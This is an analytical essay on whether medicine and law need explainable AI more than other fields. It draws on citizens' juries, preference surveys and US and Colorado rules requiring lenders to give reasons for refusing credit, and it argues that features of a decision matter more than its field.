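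Guidance issued to judges in England and Wales in 2025 accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. It also says that judges generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. A losing party may therefore never learn whether a language model wrote the first draft. She can still appeal against the reasons the judge signed, but the judgment may not show whether the draft steered the judge towards one side.

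## Whether medicine and law need explanations more than other fields

People often group medicine and law together as the fields where explanations matter most, though the two differ. A losing party in court can appeal against the judge's reasons, while a patient having a stroke needs treatment within hours and has nobody to appeal to. People who group them may mean that the public demands explanations most in these fields, that errors do the most harm there, that the law requires reasons, that researchers study these fields most, or that explanations do the most good there. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a patient may suffer terribly from a wrong diagnosis and still prefer a second scan to an explanation.

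Surveys of explainable AI often treat it as obvious that healthcare demands more interpretability than most other fields because so much is at stake. They support this with a worrying example, a policy document or another writer's opinion. For instance, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, cite a review of 84 sets of guidelines on responsible AI. The guidelines largely agreed that transparency is important but differed on what it requires. They are evidence of what organisations say they value, but to find out whether one field needs explanations more than another, researchers have to ask the same questions about both.

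### What people choose when they compare fields

The most thorough comparison comes from *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), a study of two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people listen to experts and discuss a question for several days before they vote. In early 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days on four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, choosing which job applicants to interview, and deciding which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court procedure.

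For each use, jurors chose among three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end. The second was as accurate as an expert, and people could see which inputs mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| Use | Votes for full explanation, below expert accuracy | Votes for partial explanation, expert accuracy | Votes for no explanation, above expert accuracy | Jurors who thought an explanation very or fairly important |
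|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

These votes separate medicine from law. Criminal justice came out close to recruitment, and both were far from the two medical uses.

Jurors thought an accurate stroke diagnosis could save a life, and noted that doctors don't usually explain how they reach one. They cared less about accuracy in recruitment, because they doubted there is a single best person for a job, and they thought a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted to be able to discover bias and to talk the decision through with the offender. HeRC's own project page, *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, adds that most jurors saw no general need to explain automated decisions where people would not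 usually explain theirs.

One juror said of the kidney decision, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is true of the patient who gets the kidney, but it leaves out patients who are still waiting and might want to know why the kidney went to someone else.

Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, and their votes on recruitment differed by city. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system, while Manchester's votes were evenly split. In the medical scenarios, jurors also heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be subject to its decisions. Testimony from a rejected applicant or a former defendant might have changed some votes.

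A larger experiment from 2025 found a similar but much weaker pattern. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people online to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The systems were 75%, 85% or 95% accurate, with full, partial or no transparency. Each participant considered only one use: predicting an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring loan applicants or selecting offenders for rehabilitation.

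People in the medical group were more likely to choose accuracy, with odds 1.67 to 1.88 times as high as in the other groups. The study's statistical model implies that about 43% of people would choose the most accurate system in medicine, compared with 31% in criminal justice and 29% in hiring and credit. The field, the wording and whether participants had to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in what people chose.

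Even in medicine, most of these participants gave up some accuracy for transparency, whereas about nine in ten of the jurors' medical votes went to the unexplained system. The participants spent about seven minutes on the study and chose for an organisation, not for themselves. Their medical case was also less urgent than a stroke.

### Why surveys seem to disagree

Ploug and colleagues' survey seems to contradict the juries. They asked 1,027 Danish adults to imagine that a hospital would use AI to diagnose or treat them. Each person chose 12 times between three descriptions of such a system, and could reject all three. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight respondents gave each feature.

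| Feature of the system | Weight in people's choices |
|---|---|
| Whether a doctor is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested it for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well it performs | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the diseases are | 1.5% |

Explanation carried about four times as much weight as performance. But every system in the survey performed at least as well as a doctor, because the researchers assumed that hospitals would not introduce one that performed worse. The weight of a feature in such a survey depends on how much that feature varies. If every car in a showroom has a top speed between 180 and 200 kilometres an hour, buyers will seem not to care about speed. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have counted for more if some systems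 had been worse than doctors.

This can't explain the whole difference, because most jurors preferred the better-than-expert system even over one that matched an expert and partly explained its decisions. The jurors had heard days of evidence about what greater accuracy could do for patients, while the Danish respondents read only that a system was "somewhat" or "significantly" better than a doctor.

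Both studies also suggest that people want from AI roughly what they think they already get from the professional it assists or replaces. In the Danish survey, improving an explanation from worse than a doctor's to as good as a doctor's raised a system's appeal more than twice as much as giving the worse explanation instead of none. Most jurors likewise took human practice as their standard. If people do judge AI this way, they will ask for more explanation in court, where judges give reasons, than in a scanning room.

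*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the answer depends on whether getting an explanation means giving up accuracy. It reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. In the first, 170 people rated from 1 to 5 how important an explanation was for 20 uses of AI, assuming the AI was accurate. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings were higher where more was at stake and where the AI allocated something scarce.

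In later studies, participants had to give up accuracy to get more explanation. They tended to prefer accuracy, especially when stakes were high or resources scarce. People therefore valued explanations most when they were also most willing to give them up for accuracy. These findings are compatible, since someone with more to lose has reason to want both. However, the increase in preference for accuracy was extremely small in the largest study, in which each of 1,344 people saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity.

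### Whether people faced a real choice

Nussberger and colleagues' participants answered on a slider that ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". A perfect explanation is of little use if the answers are always wrong, so it is unsurprising that participants leaned towards accuracy. The researchers add that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

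The juries' options were more realistic, but the organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that simple models sometimes do as well as complex ones. Criminal justice is an example, because in Florida a list of three rules predicted new charges about as well as the secret COMPAS software. The 15 jurors who accepted a less accurate system in that field to get a full explanation might not have had to give up accuracy.

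The choice is more realistic for stroke scans, since nobody can write a short formula for reading an image. Even there, the alternative to a black box need not be a worse system. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest running a simple model beside the complex one and showing people both results. Doctors could then at least look again at the cases where the results differ.

Surveys that leave out the trade-off with accuracy have the opposite fault. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it. A forced choice shows what people would give up if they had to, but whether they face that choice depends on the models available for the task.

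### What errors cost and what the law requires

Errors in medicine can kill people, and errors in criminal law can put them in prison. This is a strong reason to prevent errors, but explanations are only one way to do that. Better testing, a second opinion or a more accurate model can also prevent them. The jurors who chose the unexplained stroke system did so because mistakes were so serious.

The harm an error causes also varies as much within a field as between fields. Hospitals use software to schedule appointments as well as to detect cancer, and courts use it to remove names from judgments. A family that wrongly loses its welfare benefits may suffer more than a defendant who wrongly pays a small fine.

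Judged by legal duties to give reasons, law needs explanations more than medicine does, but so does lending. Judges have to give reasons for their rulings, and European lenders have to explain automated credit assessments on request. Medical device regulators generally don't require an explanation of each diagnosis.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. According to guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), this requirement is meant to help prevent and expose discrimination and to let people correct mistakes or improve their chances next time. The reasons must be the main ones and accurately describe what the lender considered.

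US law requires a lender to explain a refusal faithfully, but not to justify it. If the loan applicant lived in the United States and her move was one of the main reasons for the refusal, the bank would have to tell her so, but it would not have to explain what moving has to do with repaying a loan. Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) quotes the official interpretation, under which a lender must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if its relevance is unclear to the applicant.

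CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) held that the duty also applies to lenders whose algorithms are too complicated for them to identify the reasons. The 2023 circular tried to rule out vague answers. According to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), a lender that lowered someone's credit limit because of where she shopped could not just write "purchasing history" and had to add details such as the type of shop or what she had bought. Covington, a law firm, objected that the bureau was demanding more than the existing rules did.

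In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with one on algorithmic scores in hiring. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), it called such guidance generally non-binding and announced that it would reduce its enforcement. The withdrawal did not change the Act, so a lender that uses a black-box model still has to find the reasons for its decisions. But lenders now have less guidance on how specific those reasons must be, and less cause to expect the bureau to check them.

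Other protections for borrowers are in dispute. Two organisations sued the bureau in October 2026 for removing or narrowing three protections in the regulation that implements the Act (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The following month, the campaign group Better Markets criticised a federal bank regulator's AI guidance for ignoring the risk of discrimination when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

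Applicants' rights can also depend on where the lender got its data. For example, if rental history from a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied the report, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

From January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). Like Loomis, the applicant could correct a false entry but would not learn how much her move had counted in the decision.

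### What lawyers want and what researchers study

Lawyers who buy AI for their own work seem to care less about explanations than banks do. The *First Global Report on the State of Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice* (Jackowski and Araszkiewicz, Liquid Legal Institute, 2023) drew on more than 200 law firms, and Górski cites it as evidence that effectiveness comes before explanation in legal work. Financial institutions, by contrast, rank explainable AI high among their priorities in surveys. Górski thinks that much of an organisation's interest in explanations comes from its legal duties, and that an organisation without such duties only needs a tool that works.

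One report on law firms is weak evidence about the whole legal profession, and it doesn't cover defendants. A lawyer can read the precedents a program finds and judge whether they support the argument, so explaining how the program found them would add little. A defendant given a risk score has no similar material to check it against.

Counting research papers does not show which field needs explanations most. Richmond and colleagues' legal review covered 137 articles and Ud Din and colleagues' medical review covered 51 studies, but these counts are not comparable, because the legal review included proposals that nobody had evaluated, while the medical review included only studies involving clinicians. Even a fair count would partly reflect which data researchers can get and who funds them. For example, a military agency funded the best-known programme in explainable AI.

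Researchers also haven't shown that explanations do the most good in medicine and law. The experiments with clinicians had mixed results, and researchers have hardly tested whether explaining a risk score changes what judges do. Ranking the fields would require giving professionals in each one comparable explanations and measuring the same outcome, such as how many of the AI's errors they catch.

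### The decision rather than the field

A rival view is that the need for an explanation depends on features of the decision rather than its field. On this view, an explanation matters more if the person affected did not make the decision, if they could get it changed, and if nobody will find out later whether it was right.

| Decision | Who bears a mistake | What an objection could change | Whether anyone can check it later |
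|---|---|---|---|
| A program reports a stroke | the patient | little, because treatment cannot wait | often, from further scans |
| Another patient gets the kidney | the patient passed over | her place on the list | no, because nobody sees how she would have done with it |
| A bank refuses a loan | the applicant | the refusal | no, because she gets no chance to repay |
| A judge jails a defendant until trial | the defendant | the detention | no, because he gets no chance to flee |
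| A program suggests a precedent | the lawyer and the client | nothing, because the lawyer can ignore it | yes, by reading the case |

The kidney decision is more like the loan decision than like the stroke diagnosis, although both medical decisions may be made in the same hospital. The last column also shows why refusals need more scrutiny than approvals. A bank finds out when a loan it made goes bad, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If its formula is too harsh on people who have moved, the bank won't find the mistake in its own records, and an applicant who learns that her move counted against her may be the first person to question it.

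The best support for this view comes from another study by Nussberger and colleagues, which changed the circumstances while keeping the use of AI the same. They gave 84 people descriptions of five uses, including allocating vaccines, reviewing insurance claims and hiring. Each use came in four versions, with high or low stakes and with scarce or plentiful resources. On the 1-to-5 scale, high stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The pattern was the same for all five uses, so it can't be due to the field.

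Participants saw the four versions of each use one after another, which probably drew their attention to the differences. The study also varied only stakes and scarcity. It may matter just as much whether a person can contest a decision and whether anyone can check it later, but that part of the rival view is still supported only by argument.

The juries' votes on kidneys are evidence against the rival view. Kidneys are scarce, and a patient who is passed over may die waiting, so if that view were right, jurors would have wanted an explanation about as much as they did in recruitment. Instead, 33 of the 36 chose the unexplained system. A defender of the view can reply that jurors were thinking of the patient who receives the kidney, as the remark about the lottery suggests. Researchers could test this by asking half of a new jury to vote as patients who had just been passed over.

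Habit may explain those votes better. If people expect from a machine what they are used to getting from a professional, what they ask for will still depend on the field, because doctors and judges have different customs about giving reasons. But those customs can be wrong. Patients may be used to hearing little about how doctors allocate organs, yet a patient refused a kidney has as good a claim to reasons as one refused the last intensive care bed.
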